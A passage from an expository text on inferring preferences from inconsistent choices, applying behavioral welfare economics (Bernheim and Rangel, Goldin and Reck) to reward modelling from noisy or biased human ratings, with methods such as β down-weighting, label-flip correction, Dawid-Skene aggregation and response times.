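One way to settle conflicts between choices is to let people choose between the choice situations. Bernheim objects that this only adds another choice in another context, and his objection has a formal counterpart here. Adding choices can only widen the gaps in the ranking, so the new choice settles nothing unless the analyst also deletes the choice it conflicts with. To do that, the analyst needs a reason to trust the new choice more. The analyst could look for one in a further choice, between the new situation and that of the deleted choice, but the same question would then arise about that choice, with no natural place to stop.

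The new choice may also be made under the same conditions as one of the conflicting choices. Suppose someone chooses fruit on Thursday for Friday's lunch, but takes cake when Friday's lunch comes. People disagree about whether it is better to choose in advance, away from the cake, or in front of it. Asking the person on Wednesday which choice should count doesn't help, because they would also be answering in advance and away from the cake, as they were on Thursday.

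A coherence rule would keep the choices that fit together and delete the isolated exceptions. But any choice is coherent if it is compared with few enough others. In the pension example, the choices within each context fit a single ranking perfectly, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one context over the other.

The rule works better when only one kind of decision reflects a single point of view. For example, a person can commit to a whole spending plan at one moment, or decide a little at a time and keep changing their mind. Bernheim and Rangel show that if an analyst keeps only the full commitments, the best plan in a standard model of impatience is the one the person would choose at the start. Later commitments can't contradict it, because nobody can choose how much to spend in a period that has already passed.

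A simplicity rule would keep the easiest decisions, presumably single choices between two options. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. The unambiguous choice relation doesn't rank taking the jam against taking nothing, whereas a simplicity rule would favour the jam. But an analyst who keeps only pairwise choices loses the guarantee against cycles. Doing so may still be justified if the evidence shows that longer lists distort choices and pairs don't.

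The last rule is to go with the majority of cases, but it is unclear how to count them. An analyst can create more contexts by varying a trivial detail, and weighting contexts by how often people meet them in daily life may give a different majority. In the S and L data, the majority would switch from L to S if enough of the comparisons came from the reference-answer context. A rare context can also be the best one for making decisions. Few people have the fees explained to them when they choose a pension fund, but that is not a good reason to ignore the choices of those who do.

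### How much guidance the ranking gives on real choices

If people contradict themselves often enough, the unambiguous choice relation will rank almost nothing. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2020) measured how much it ranks in two data sets. They kept every choice, which gives the relation the hardest test.

The first set came from an experiment in which 102 students chose among plans for receiving €48 in instalments. The plans were divided into two groups of four, and each student chose once from every possible menu within each group, 22 menus in all. The second set recorded the grocery purchases of 1,193 single-person households over ten years. About half of the students and all of the households made choices that produced a cycle under ordinary revealed preference, in which a single choice of x over y is enough to rank x above y. The results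 in the table are for these inconsistent choosers.

| | Students | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of options ranked | 80% | 99.2% |
| Average number of options left as possibly best | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Selten's index | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Highest possible index | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Selten's index is the share of choices that a theory predicts correctly, minus the share of available options that it allows. The unambiguous choice relation never contradicts the choices used to build it, so the first share is always 1. With two options, the index is 0.5 if the relation leaves one as possibly best and 0 if it leaves both. The students' highest possible score is lower mainly because their menus were short.

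The relation therefore narrowed most menus to one or two options. It matters where the gaps are, as well as how many there are. If someone always takes A but wavers between B and C when A is absent, the gap between B and C doesn't affect what they should get from all three. If they waver between B and C but both are better than A, the gap is at the top, and the relation can't identify a single best option.

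These results may be somewhat too favorable. Any two plans appeared together in only four of the eleven menus in their group, and the students saw each menu once, so they had few chances to contradict themselves. The households' record covers 120 different bundles of groceries, one for each month, so a household could reveal a preference for one bundle over another only in the month it bought that bundle. With more repetition, the relation would probably have ranked fewer pairs.

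The relation can have cycles when the data don't include choices from every set, as it did for 19% of the households. Bouacida and Martin tested a stricter relation, the transitive core, which keeps a revealed preference for x over y only if it fits with how both compare with every other option. The transitive core had no cycles in either dataset, but it left an average of 1.60 bundles as possibly best for the households.

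Guidance with high predictive power is precise but can still be wrong, because someone who made the same mistake every time would also get a complete ranking.

### Can an option that always wins be worse?

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that the relation typically leaves many options unranked, and that it ranks fewer of them as the data set grows. They prefer to assume that people have a true ranking, state a theory of how errors distort it, and use that theory to infer the ranking from observed choices.

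They also give an example in which the relation gives the wrong answer. Someone ranks four options twice, first as c, b, a, d and then as d, b, a, c. Since b is above a both times, the unambiguous choice relation also places b above a. But suppose an observer believes that whenever this person mistakenly reverses two options, they also reverse everything between those two in their true ranking.

Only two true rankings fit both answers under this theory: c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. In both, a is above b. If the true ranking is c, a, b, d, for instance, the person made a small error on the first occasion by swapping a and b, and reversed the whole list on the second.

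To see why b can't truly be above a, suppose that it is and that d is below both. On the second occasion the person put d above b. According to the theory, they should then have reversed b and a as well, because a lies between b and d. But they left b above a. The other possible positions of c and d lead to similar contradictions.

Rubinstein and Salant made an earlier version of this objection by applying the relation to a model of choices from lists. Bernheim replied that they had skipped the first step. If there is good evidence that a context misleads people, an analyst should delete the choices made in it before ranking anything. In his view, they used such evidence to justify their model of how people go wrong, then ignored it when they applied the relation.

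This reply also partly works for the four options. If the observer has evidence for the theory of errors, then both answers about a and b are wrong, and the observer should delete them. After deletion, the relation no longer ranks a and b wrongly, but it doesn't rank them at all, even though the theory implies that a is better. Deletion therefore removes a known error without recovering the preference behind it. Without evidence for the theory, the observer has no more reason to believe that a is better than to believe the theory.

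### What consistent choosers reveal

The unambiguous choice relation describes one chooser seen in several contexts. Most datasets contain many choosers, each seen in a single context, so nobody can tell which of them would have chosen differently in another context. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows that an analyst can still learn something about the group's preferences.

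In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. 40% of customers allow it when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out. Suppose the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and no one rejects an option because it is the default. Then the 40% who opted in would have allowed it under either policy, and the 35% who opted out would have refused under either. The remaining 25% of customers go along with whichever default they are given.

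So 75% of customers choose consistently, and 40/75 of these, or about 53%, prefer to allow the use of their data. In general, let q₀ be the share who take an option when the context discourages it, and q₁ the share who take it when the context encourages it. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer the option is

q₀ / (q₀ + 1 − q₁).

This result depends on four assumptions. The context must not change what people prefer. The people in the two contexts must be alike, as they are after random assignment. Everyone who would make the same choice in both contexts must prefer what they choose. The context must push everyone it affects in the same direction. If some customers reject whichever option is the default, the formula counts half of them as consistent supporters and half as consistent opponents, which moves the estimate toward 50%.

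We can't tell what the 25% who follow the default prefer from their choices. All of them might want to allow the use of their data, or none might, so the share of all customers who want to allow it could be anywhere from 40% to 65%.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan in 1998. Enrolment among new employees rose from 49.1% before the change to 85.9% after it. The formula implies that 63.2% of employees choose consistently and that 77.7% of these prefer to enrol. Goldin and Reck could draw precise conclusions about the whole workforce only by making assumptions about the employees who follow the default.

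| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They are no more likely than consistent employees to prefer enrolling | 0% to 77.7% | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They match consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
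| They follow the default when little is at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The second assumption looks doubtful, because groups with more consistent employees also tended to have a larger share who preferred to enrol. The last two are more plausible but give different answers, depending on why people stay with a default. Still, close to half of employees prefer to enrol even in the worst case, and a clear majority do under the more specific assumptions. But if some employees might reject an option because it is the default, the data show only that at least 35% of the workforce prefers to enrol.

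Another way to learn about people who follow the default is to change how strongly the default affects them. Goldin and Reck suggest varying the time pressure, for example. Suppose that with more time, 45% of the internet company's customers allow the use of their data under opt-in and 50% do under opt-out. Then 95% choose consistently, up from 75%, and the share who consistently allow it rises from 40% to 45%. So of the 20% whom the extra time made consistent, a quarter prefer to allow it. The 5% who still follow the default could have different preferences.

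Bernheim questions whether we have good reason to assume that each person has one stable preference across contexts. The assumption about consistent choosers can also fail, because an employee who is too focused on the present might refuse to enrol under both policies and regret it later.

To apply the method to S and L, suppose each comparison came from a different rater, the developer assigned raters to contexts at random, and the time limit could push raters toward L but not toward S. Then 20% of raters would choose S in both contexts, 30% would choose L in both, and 50% would switch. Only 40% of the consistent raters would therefore prefer S, while deleting the hurried choices suggests that 70% of all raters do.

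The two figures differ because of the raters who switch. The developer counts all of these raters as preferring S by deleting the hurried choices. This is reasonable if there is evidence that the time limit misled them and the reference answer did not. Without that evidence, the share of all raters who prefer S could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

### Ranking options from noisy ratings

The unambiguous choice relation ranks x above y only if y is never chosen when x is available. Rater data almost never meet this strict standard. Even with the reference answer at hand, 30 of the hundred raters chose L, so the relation leaves S and L unranked whether or not the developer deletes the hurried choices.

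The problem arises partly because the developer has pooled choices from different people. The hundred raters might all be perfectly consistent, with 70 who prefer S and 30 who prefer L. The relation could then rank the two answers for each rater, but not for the group.

Noise can keep the relation from ranking two answers even when there is only one rater. In the Boltzmann model, a rater whose reward for one answer is 3 units higher than for another chooses the better one about 95% of the time. The chance that they never choose the worse one is 38% over 20 comparisons and below 1% over 100. Every option has some chance of being chosen in this model, so with unlimited data the relation would rank nothing. Rubinstein and Salant's complaint that the gaps grow with the data is therefore especially serious here.

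Raters also usually compare only two answers at a time, so there is no guarantee that their choices won't form cycles. Developers could restore that guarantee for a single consistent rater by also asking for choices from larger sets of answers, but this wouldn't solve the problem of noise.

Noise also undermines Goldin and Reck's calculation. Suppose all the raters prefer S by the same amount but choose randomly according to the Boltzmann model, and the time limit shifts their choices toward L. The shares could still be 70% and 20%, and the formula would imply that 60% of consistent raters prefer L, because it treats random variation as a difference between people.

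One response is to use how often people make each choice. Bouacida and Martin describe a method by Apesteguia and Ballester that searches for the complete ranking closest to the observed choices. For each choice, it counts the available options that a candidate ranking places above the chosen one, then adds up these counts. The ranking with the lowest total is the closest. If people choose S 70 times and L 30 times, ranking S first gives a total of 30 and ranking L first gives 70, so the method ranks S first. Bouacida and Martin also mention a method by Chambers and Hayashi that derives a complete ranking from the distribution of choices.

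These methods can handle noise, but the objection to majority rules applies to them too. If the developer includes the hurried choices, L has the lower total, 90 against 110, and the result again depends on how many comparisons came from each context. A developer who uses frequencies can drop the requirement that nobody ever chooses the worse option, but still has to decide which contexts to keep.

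Another approach is to estimate rewards separately in each retained context, and rank x above y only if x has the higher reward in all of them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if a chooser maximises some utility function in each context, and every choice set appears in every context, then the unambiguous choice relation ranks x above y exactly when x has the higher utility in every context. Replacing those utilities with estimated rewards allows for noise, while still leaving two options unranked when contexts really conflict about them. The ranking can't contain a cycle, because every option has a numerical reward in each context.

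This approach gives the same pattern for S and L as in the pension example. The reward difference is 0.85 with the reference answer and −1.39 under the time limit, so the two answers are unranked. Once the developer deletes the choices made under the time limit, S ranks above L.

Deleting the flagged choices halves the developer's sample, which raises the standard error of the estimate from about 0.14 for the pooled data to about 0.22 for the hundred retained choices. If the true difference is 0.85, this increase is small compared with the error in the pooled estimate of −0.20, which is too low by more than 1.

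Deleting flagged choices can make the estimate less accurate when the distortion is small. Suppose 66 of the hundred hurried raters had chosen S. Pooling would then give about 0.75 on average, which is slightly too low, but its root mean square error, which includes both bias and noise, would be about 0.18, compared with 0.22 after deletion. A developer might then do better to keep the hurried choices or give them partial weight.

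Deleting choices can also change whose preferences the developer learns, even if the flags are correct. If the flagged choices come mostly from certain raters, the remaining raters may want different things from them, just as the consistent employees were more likely to prefer a pension than those who followed the default. If the hurried raters had worked on a different set of prompts, deleting their choices would leave no evidence about those prompts.

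### When every choice is flagged

Sometimes the first step deletes every choice. For example, the raters with the reference answer may have copied it without thinking, and the hurried raters had no time to read.

The best remedy is to create a context without these problems. In an example from Bernheim, Norman knows little about personal finance and would save nothing for retirement if left alone. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would lead him to save 10% of his income, but he would learn nothing from them. Both choices are therefore suspect. Bernheim suggests a third context, in which an adviser explains the consequences of each option without recommending any and checks that Norman has understood.

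Suppose Norman then decides to save 8%, and would choose 10% over saving nothing. The advertisements are then better for him than being left alone, even though his response to them is not good evidence of what he wants. Giving everyone an adviser might cost too much, but an analyst can give advisers to a small number of people, see what they choose, and use the result to judge a cheaper policy. The developer could likewise pay a few raters to check the facts in S and L for themselves, with no time limit and no reference answer to copy.

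Some people can't make reliable choices in any context. Bernheim and Rangel give young children and people with dementia as examples, and suggest replacing their deleted choices with those of similar people whose decisions are not suspect. "Similar" could mean that the two people make the same choices wherever both choose reliably, or that they respond the same way to the same experiences.

The substitute has to resemble the person in what they feel as well as in what they choose. Someone having a severe anxiety attack may be unable to decide anything, but a calm person's choices would be a poor guide to what they need because the calm person isn't suffering. Bernheim and Rangel propose studying how feelings affect the choices of people who can decide, then predicting what those people would choose if they felt the same distress.

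Replacing ordinary raters with experts is a version of this method and has the same weakness. An expert may be better at spotting a wrong date but care less about a friendly tone. The developer can reasonably use the expert's judgment of the facts, but has to show separately that the expert and the raters want the same things from an answer.

Analysts can also predict reliable choices from other kinds of evidence. If people misjudge how much they will dislike a long commute, their choice of home is a poor guide to what they want, but their reported satisfaction after moving may show what they would have chosen had they known. Bernheim recommends treating this as a prediction problem. An analyst then doesn't have to decide whether "happiness" or "life satisfaction" is the correct measure, and can use both, along with physical responses such as heart rate, keeping whatever improves the prediction.

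However, the analyst needs some reliable choices to test what improves the forecast. If every choice between S and L is suspect, the reliable ones must come from other comparisons, and the analyst must assume that the same signs of satisfaction predict choices equally well in both cases.

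## Giving flagged choices less weight

If deletion is the only option, a developer who is only fairly sure that ten seconds was too short must still keep or delete all hundred hurried comparisons of S and L. With the Boltzmann model, the developer can instead set the rationality parameter, β, below 1 for flagged comparisons, leave it at 1 for the rest, and fit one reward function to all the comparisons.

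### How a lower β changes the estimate

To fit the reward function, the developer looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Let d stand for r(S) − r(L). Each choice of S pulls the estimate of d up by

β × (1 − P(S over L)),

and each choice of L pulls it down by β × (1 − P(L over S)). The estimate settles where the pulls balance. A choice that the model already expected has little effect, and so does any choice with a low β. At β = 0 a choice has no effect at all, which is the same as deleting it.

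Suppose the developer sets β to 1 for the comparisons made with the reference answer and 0.2 for the hurried ones, which gives an estimate of about 0.55 for d. At that value, the model predicts that about 63 of the hundred raters with the reference answer will choose S. The actual number was 70, which creates a net upward pull on the estimate of about 6.6. The model predicts that about 53 of the hurried raters will choose S, but only 20 did. This shortfall of 33, multiplied by 0.2, creates an equal downward pull.

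| β for the hurried comparisons | Estimate of r(S) − r(L) |
|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0 (deletion) | 0.85 |

If the time limit misled the raters, 0.55 is much better than the pooled estimate but still too low, because a low β only allows for carelessness, which can't explain the hurried votes. If raters prefer S by 0.85 and choose with β = 0.2 when hurried, about 54 of a hundred should choose S. Even if they tossed coins, S would have less than a one in a billion chance of getting 20 votes or fewer. The model has no term for whatever led the hurried raters toward L, so part of the error ends up in the estimated reward.

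Lowering β also makes the hurried comparisons imply a larger difference between S and L. Fitted on their own with β = 0.2, they imply a difference of ln(20/80)/0.2, or about −6.93, which is five times the −1.39 they imply at β = 1. Under the model's assumptions, raters this careless could reach 80% agreement only if L were far better. A developer can avoid this by leaving β at 1 and multiplying each hurried comparison's contribution to the fit by 0.2. The hundred votes then count as twenty, 4 for S and 16 for L, and the estimate is 0.48, although the systematic error still pulls it down.

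When the errors really are random, a lower β corrects for them. If 54 of the hurried raters had chosen S, pooling would have given 0.49, because the noise dilutes the preference. Either setting β to 0.2 or deleting the hurried comparisons would have brought the estimate back to about 0.85. The information in a comparison shrinks with the square of β, so the hundred hurried comparisons add only about 5% to the information from the other hundred at β = 0.2, but would add about 50% at β = 0.7. Down-weighting is therefore most useful for somewhat noisy choices, and hardly differs from deletion for very noisy ones.

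### Setting β by rater or by context

The most common refinement gives each rater their own β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these values together with the rewards, without test questions. Its β runs from −1 to 1. A rater at 1 follows the ordinary Boltzmann model, a rater at 0 chooses at random, and a rater at −1 picks the worse option as reliably as a rater at 1 picks the better one.

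The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the rewards fixed and gives a higher β to raters who tend to pick options with high estimated rewards. It then holds the β values fixed and re-estimates the rewards, giving more weight to choices by raters with a higher β.

On real data this helped only a little. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older. The new method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly by true age, compared with 79.01% for the plain model with the same β for everyone. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age gaps, which may have left little to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the scores were 69.59% and 68.04%. The method's advantage became large when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who clicked at random, always picked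 the same side or deliberately gave wrong answers. The plain model's performance fell substantially as the researchers raised the share of spammers to 44%.

As with a single β, the comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, so Shejole and colleagues fix it by convention. Because β can now be negative, the comparisons are also consistent with the whole ranking being reversed and every rater who seems reliable being an adversary. To rule this out, the analyst needs another assumption, such as that most raters are trying to choose well.

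One β per rater is also too coarse for someone who judges history answers well and computer code badly. Liu and colleagues describe two extensions in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: letting β vary with the type of prompt, and predicting it from a rater's background. They also point out that a developer who knows the β's can use them to send each comparison to the rater whose answer would be most informative.

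β can depend on the form of the feedback too, since people may be more careful when they compare two options than when they demonstrate a task. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits a separate β to each type of feedback. When the researchers assumed a default value instead, their estimates of the reward got worse as they raised the default above the true values, while lowering it narrowed the gap with the fitted version. This suggests that a developer who is unsure of β should guess low.

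### An AI judge that sets β for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every single comparison its own β. An AI judge reads the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The formula is

β = logistic(k(θ − D)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

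The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k determines how sharply β falls around it. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30, so a comparison with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The formula allows any weight between 0 and 1, but in practice it comes close to either keeping each comparison at full weight or deleting it.

Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions that psychologists and AI researchers designed to provoke biases. The smaller, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases, after the researchers left out stereotyping. A typical question describes Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist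 movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be more likely than the first.

The researchers reduced each question to two responses, one correct (or least biased) and one that showed the bias. They generated the preference labels themselves, without human raters. By default, three of the four labels for each question favoured the biased response. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and counted how often the language model gave the unbiased answer.

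| Training | Unbiased answers on CogBias |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| 3 to 1 biased labels, fixed β | about 1.7% |
| 3 to 1 biased labels, β set by the judge | 67.6% |

Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 gave about equally bad results, as the Boltzmann model predicts. When three in four labels favour the biased response, the best-fitting reward difference is ln(3)/β in its favour, so changing β for all the labels changes the size of the difference but not its sign. Drawing β at random for each question didn't help either.

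The judge succeeds by giving different weights to labels on the same question. If the three biased choices have β = 0.05 and the unbiased one has β = 0.95, the reward difference becomes about 2.5 in favour of the unbiased response. On BRU, the model trained this way gave the unbiased answer 49.2% of the time, compared with 9% to 10% for fixed β. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions, that gain could be due to chance.

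The method still worked when more of the labels were biased. With five biased labels for each unbiased one, 53.5% of the model's answers on CogBias were unbiased. Training barely changed the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

### What the judge has to know

The results depend entirely on D describing the response that the rater chose. In a further test on BRU, Horter and colleagues let β depend only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias. The model gave 9.4% unbiased answers, no better than the 9.9% for fixed β. Flagging a question in this way lowers the weight of all four of its labels equally, so the majority label stays the same.

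But a judge that looks at the choice also gives different weights to two raters who read equally carefully and disagree, so its flags can create a preference that the raters don't have. The risk is small on these questions because the researchers know which response is better. But if raters really did prefer one of two writing styles by 3 to 1, and the judge considered that style a sign of bias, the same calculation would produce a reward model that preferred the other style. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a danger of paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Those experiments are a reason to distrust choices made in such situations, but they are weaker evidence about any particular choice, and giving choices less weight because of the situation alone did not improve the model.

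The judge also has to be good at spotting the bias. For CogBias, the judge was a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which identified the more biased of two responses 82.2% of the time after some calibration. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find the types it systematically got wrong, and reversed its scores for those. They also used questions with known answers to help choose k and θ.

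For the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point. The model with fixed β already gave almost no unbiased answers, so a poor judge could hardly have made it worse, and the lack of harm is less reassuring than Horter and colleagues suggest. If the judge had confused the two responses in my calculation, the reward difference in favour of the biased response would have grown from 1.1 to about 4.9.

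For S and L, the judge would have to detect the error in L that the hurried raters missed. This may be easy for a capable model, but a developer who trusts the judge to do this could ask it which answer is correct and would hardly need the raters. The method is more attractive when the judge can detect a mistake in a rater's reasoning more reliably than it can rank the responses.

### Labels that might be flipped

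The main alternative to a low β is to assume that the rater forms a preference in the usual way and that something then sometimes reverses the label. A rater might click the wrong button or misread which response is on the left. If p is the probability that the rater prefers S, and ε is the probability of a flip, the recorded label favours S with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

A developer who knows ε can replace p with this expression when fitting the rewards. The loss for each recorded choice is then the negative log of its probability after flipping. Suppose 62% of labels favour S and the flip rate is 20%. Solving for p gives (0.62 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.7, which raises the estimated reward difference from 0.49 to 0.85. At ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above that each label counts as evidence for the opposite choice.

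Flips and low β imply different error rates on easy comparisons. With β = 0.2, a rater still makes mistakes when the reward difference is 10, but hardly any when it is 30. With a flip rate of 10%, the rater gets one label in ten wrong however obvious the answer is. A low β therefore better describes someone who can't see small differences, while flips better describe accidents.

Neither describes the hurried raters. If 70% of them preferred S, flipping every label would still have left S with 30 votes, but it received 20.

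*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the flip rate ε differ between comparisons, whereas earlier methods assumed one rate for the whole dataset. The rate varies because a rater is more likely to slip on two long, similar answers than on two short, different ones. The method predicts ε from the length of the responses, how improbable they are under the language model, and the gap between their current rewards. These features don't depend on which response the rater chose, so the estimated flip rate doesn't directly penalise one side, whereas the judge's D can.

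The corrected loss also reduces the effect of surprising labels. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the model currently gives a recorded choice only a 2% chance of matching the true preference. In ordinary training, that label would have one of the largest effects on the model. Under the corrected loss, its effect is about 14% as large, because a flip is the likelier explanation. This protects an accurate model from wrong labels, but it can also keep an inaccurate model from learning from correct ones. Xu and colleagues therefore use the language model's early training to fit the flip rates before they start alternating between training the model and fitting the rates. On one dataset, leaving out this warm-up reduced accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%.

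To test the method, they flipped labels in two public datasets and measured how often the trained model ranked the responses in the order given by the original labels. The results below are for a small model, Pythia-1B, on the UltraFeedback dataset. They compare the method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the labels as given, and with the best of four other methods.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | Method of Xu and colleagues |
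|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

The method did about as well with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%, which suggests that it identified most of the flips. These flips were easier to identify than real raters' errors would be because they followed a pattern. Xu and colleagues flipped a label whenever a formula based on features of the comparison exceeded a threshold, and the correction used some of the same features. They did withhold the features other than length from the correction. With no added flips, the method ranked responses somewhat better than the other methods tested, but an AI evaluator did not prefer its answers to those of the model trained with DPO.

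Xu and colleagues also prove that if the flip rates are correct, then with enough data the corrected loss leads to the same reward function as clean labels would. If the reward function is correct, they prove that the estimated flip rates converge to the true ones. These results don't guarantee that someone who starts with neither the correct flip rates nor the correct reward function will find both. This is a smaller version of the problem of the planner and the reward function.

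### Reliability estimated from agreement

Another method uses agreement among raters who label the same items to estimate each rater's error rates, without knowing any of the correct answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979. Their model assumes that every item has one true label and that, for each true label, a rater has a fixed probability of reporting each possible label.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with the guess, then uses those rates to calculate a new probability for every label. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

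Suppose the procedure has found that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first picks S and the other two pick L. If S and L were equally likely to be better beforehand and the raters err independently, the odds in favour of S are 9 × (2/3) × (2/3), or 4 to 1, even though most of the raters picked L.

Weighting labels by their reliability can work well. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators of varying skill, with three labelling each product. When errors depended on the true category, Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each annotator's error rates separately for each category, recovered 88.1% of the labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. Giving each annotator a single weight did no better than majority voting, because one weight can't represent an annotator who often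 misses one category but rarely misses the other.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It estimates the probability that each preference label is correct, trains the model with those probabilities in place of the labels, and repeats both steps.

All of this relies on raters making different mistakes. Suppose a hundred comparisons each pit a correct answer against a longer one with an error. Four hurried raters independently pick the longer answer 80% of the time, and one careful rater picks the correct answer 90% of the time. The majority favours the longer answer in about 83 of the hundred comparisons. Each hurried rater agrees with the majority about 81% of the time, and the careful rater only 26%. The careful rater therefore looks worse than random when the procedure first calculates error rates, and it treats their vote for the correct answer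 as evidence against that answer.

The original S and L data show the same thing. If the developer fits the two β's to the data, allowing each to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best fit gives the raters with the reference answer a β of 0 and puts L ahead. The hurried raters look more consistent because their 80 to 20 split is more lopsided than the other group's 70 to 30 split. The developer knows that the hurried raters had ten seconds to read two answers, but the calculation doesn't use that fact.

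In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured shared errors among AI models, which developers increasingly use in place of human raters. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of a hundred people as correct. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, each model was wrong about a third of the time, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for correlated raters, nine such models are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones.

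A majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse, at 70.7%. Across four datasets, no stable way of combining the votes closed more than 11% of the gap, even with weights based on the correct answers. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Human raters shared fewer errors, but Kohli estimates that ten of them were worth only about four to six independent ones.

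Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object to treating pairs on which raters disagree the same as unanimous ones. Giving disputed pairs less weight makes sense if disagreement comes from noise. Disagreement could also come from different tastes, and the method would then give less weight to exactly the comparisons where people want different things. Unanimous raters, meanwhile, might all have missed the same error. *JABER* (2026) allows for this by estimating the probability that a label is correct jointly with the probability that the raters share a bias, and it updates both as new judgments come in.

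### Response times

Response time is easy to record and doesn't depend on what other raters do. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how well they expect each piece of feedback to match the rater's real preferences. According to Horter and colleagues, the adjustment uses signals including clicks, time spent and a model's prediction of how difficult the comparison is. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods.

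A quick answer could mean that the rater didn't read the responses or that the choice was obvious. Psychologists have a standard account of the second possibility, the drift-diffusion model, in which a chooser accumulates noisy evidence until the evidence reaches one of two boundaries. A stronger preference moves the evidence toward a boundary faster, so the chooser decides sooner.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use this model to measure the strength of preferences. Let z be 1 when the chooser takes S and −1 when they take L, and let t be the time taken. With the boundaries at ½ and −½, the model implies that

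r(S) − r(L) = ½ × (average of z)/(average of t).

If 73% of choices favour S, the average of z is 0.46. An average time of 0.23, in the model's units, then gives a reward difference of 1.

Sun and colleagues wanted a reward model that could adapt to a new person from a few of their choices, without retraining. They prove that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited data, and that adding response times "restores identifiability". If β is known to be 1, the limit comes from their network, because unlimited choices already determine every reward difference, as the logarithm of the odds. The network fails because it can only apply one fixed linear rule to an average of the person's choices, and the true relationship is curved. Dividing by response time makes the relationship linear.

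In one experiment, 42 people chose between gambles over snack foods. Given 16 choices from a person it hadn't trained on, a small language model predicted that person's other choices with 63.1% accuracy. Adding response times raised accuracy to 70.5%. With only four choices, the gain was about two percentage points. In a simulation, response times greatly improved accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of people but slightly reduced it for familiar ones.

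The formula can mislead when a context changes how cautious people are. Suppose the true reward difference is 1 and a time limit makes raters settle for half as much evidence. They would choose S less often, 62% of the time instead of 73%, but decide almost four times as fast. With the original boundaries, the formula would give a difference of 2, doubling the apparent strength of the preference because the raters were less cautious.

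Estimating the boundaries separately for each context would correct this error. But if most of the hurried raters still picked L, the estimated difference would be negative, because the choices determine its sign and response time affects only its size. Response times also include reading time, so a vote on two long answers will be slow whatever the rater thinks of them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

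The developer can also use response time more simply, without a theory of preference strength. A rater who votes two seconds after two long answers appear can't have read both, so the developer can give that vote a β close to 0, whichever answer the rater picked. This would reduce the weight of the fastest hurried votes, but not of a vote from a rater who used all ten seconds and still missed the error in L.

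## Modelling the error and correcting for it

Giving the hurried comparisons of S and L less weight reduces the bias they introduce toward L but doesn't remove it. A developer who can describe how the time limit misleads people can instead include that error in the model of choice and estimate it together with the preference.

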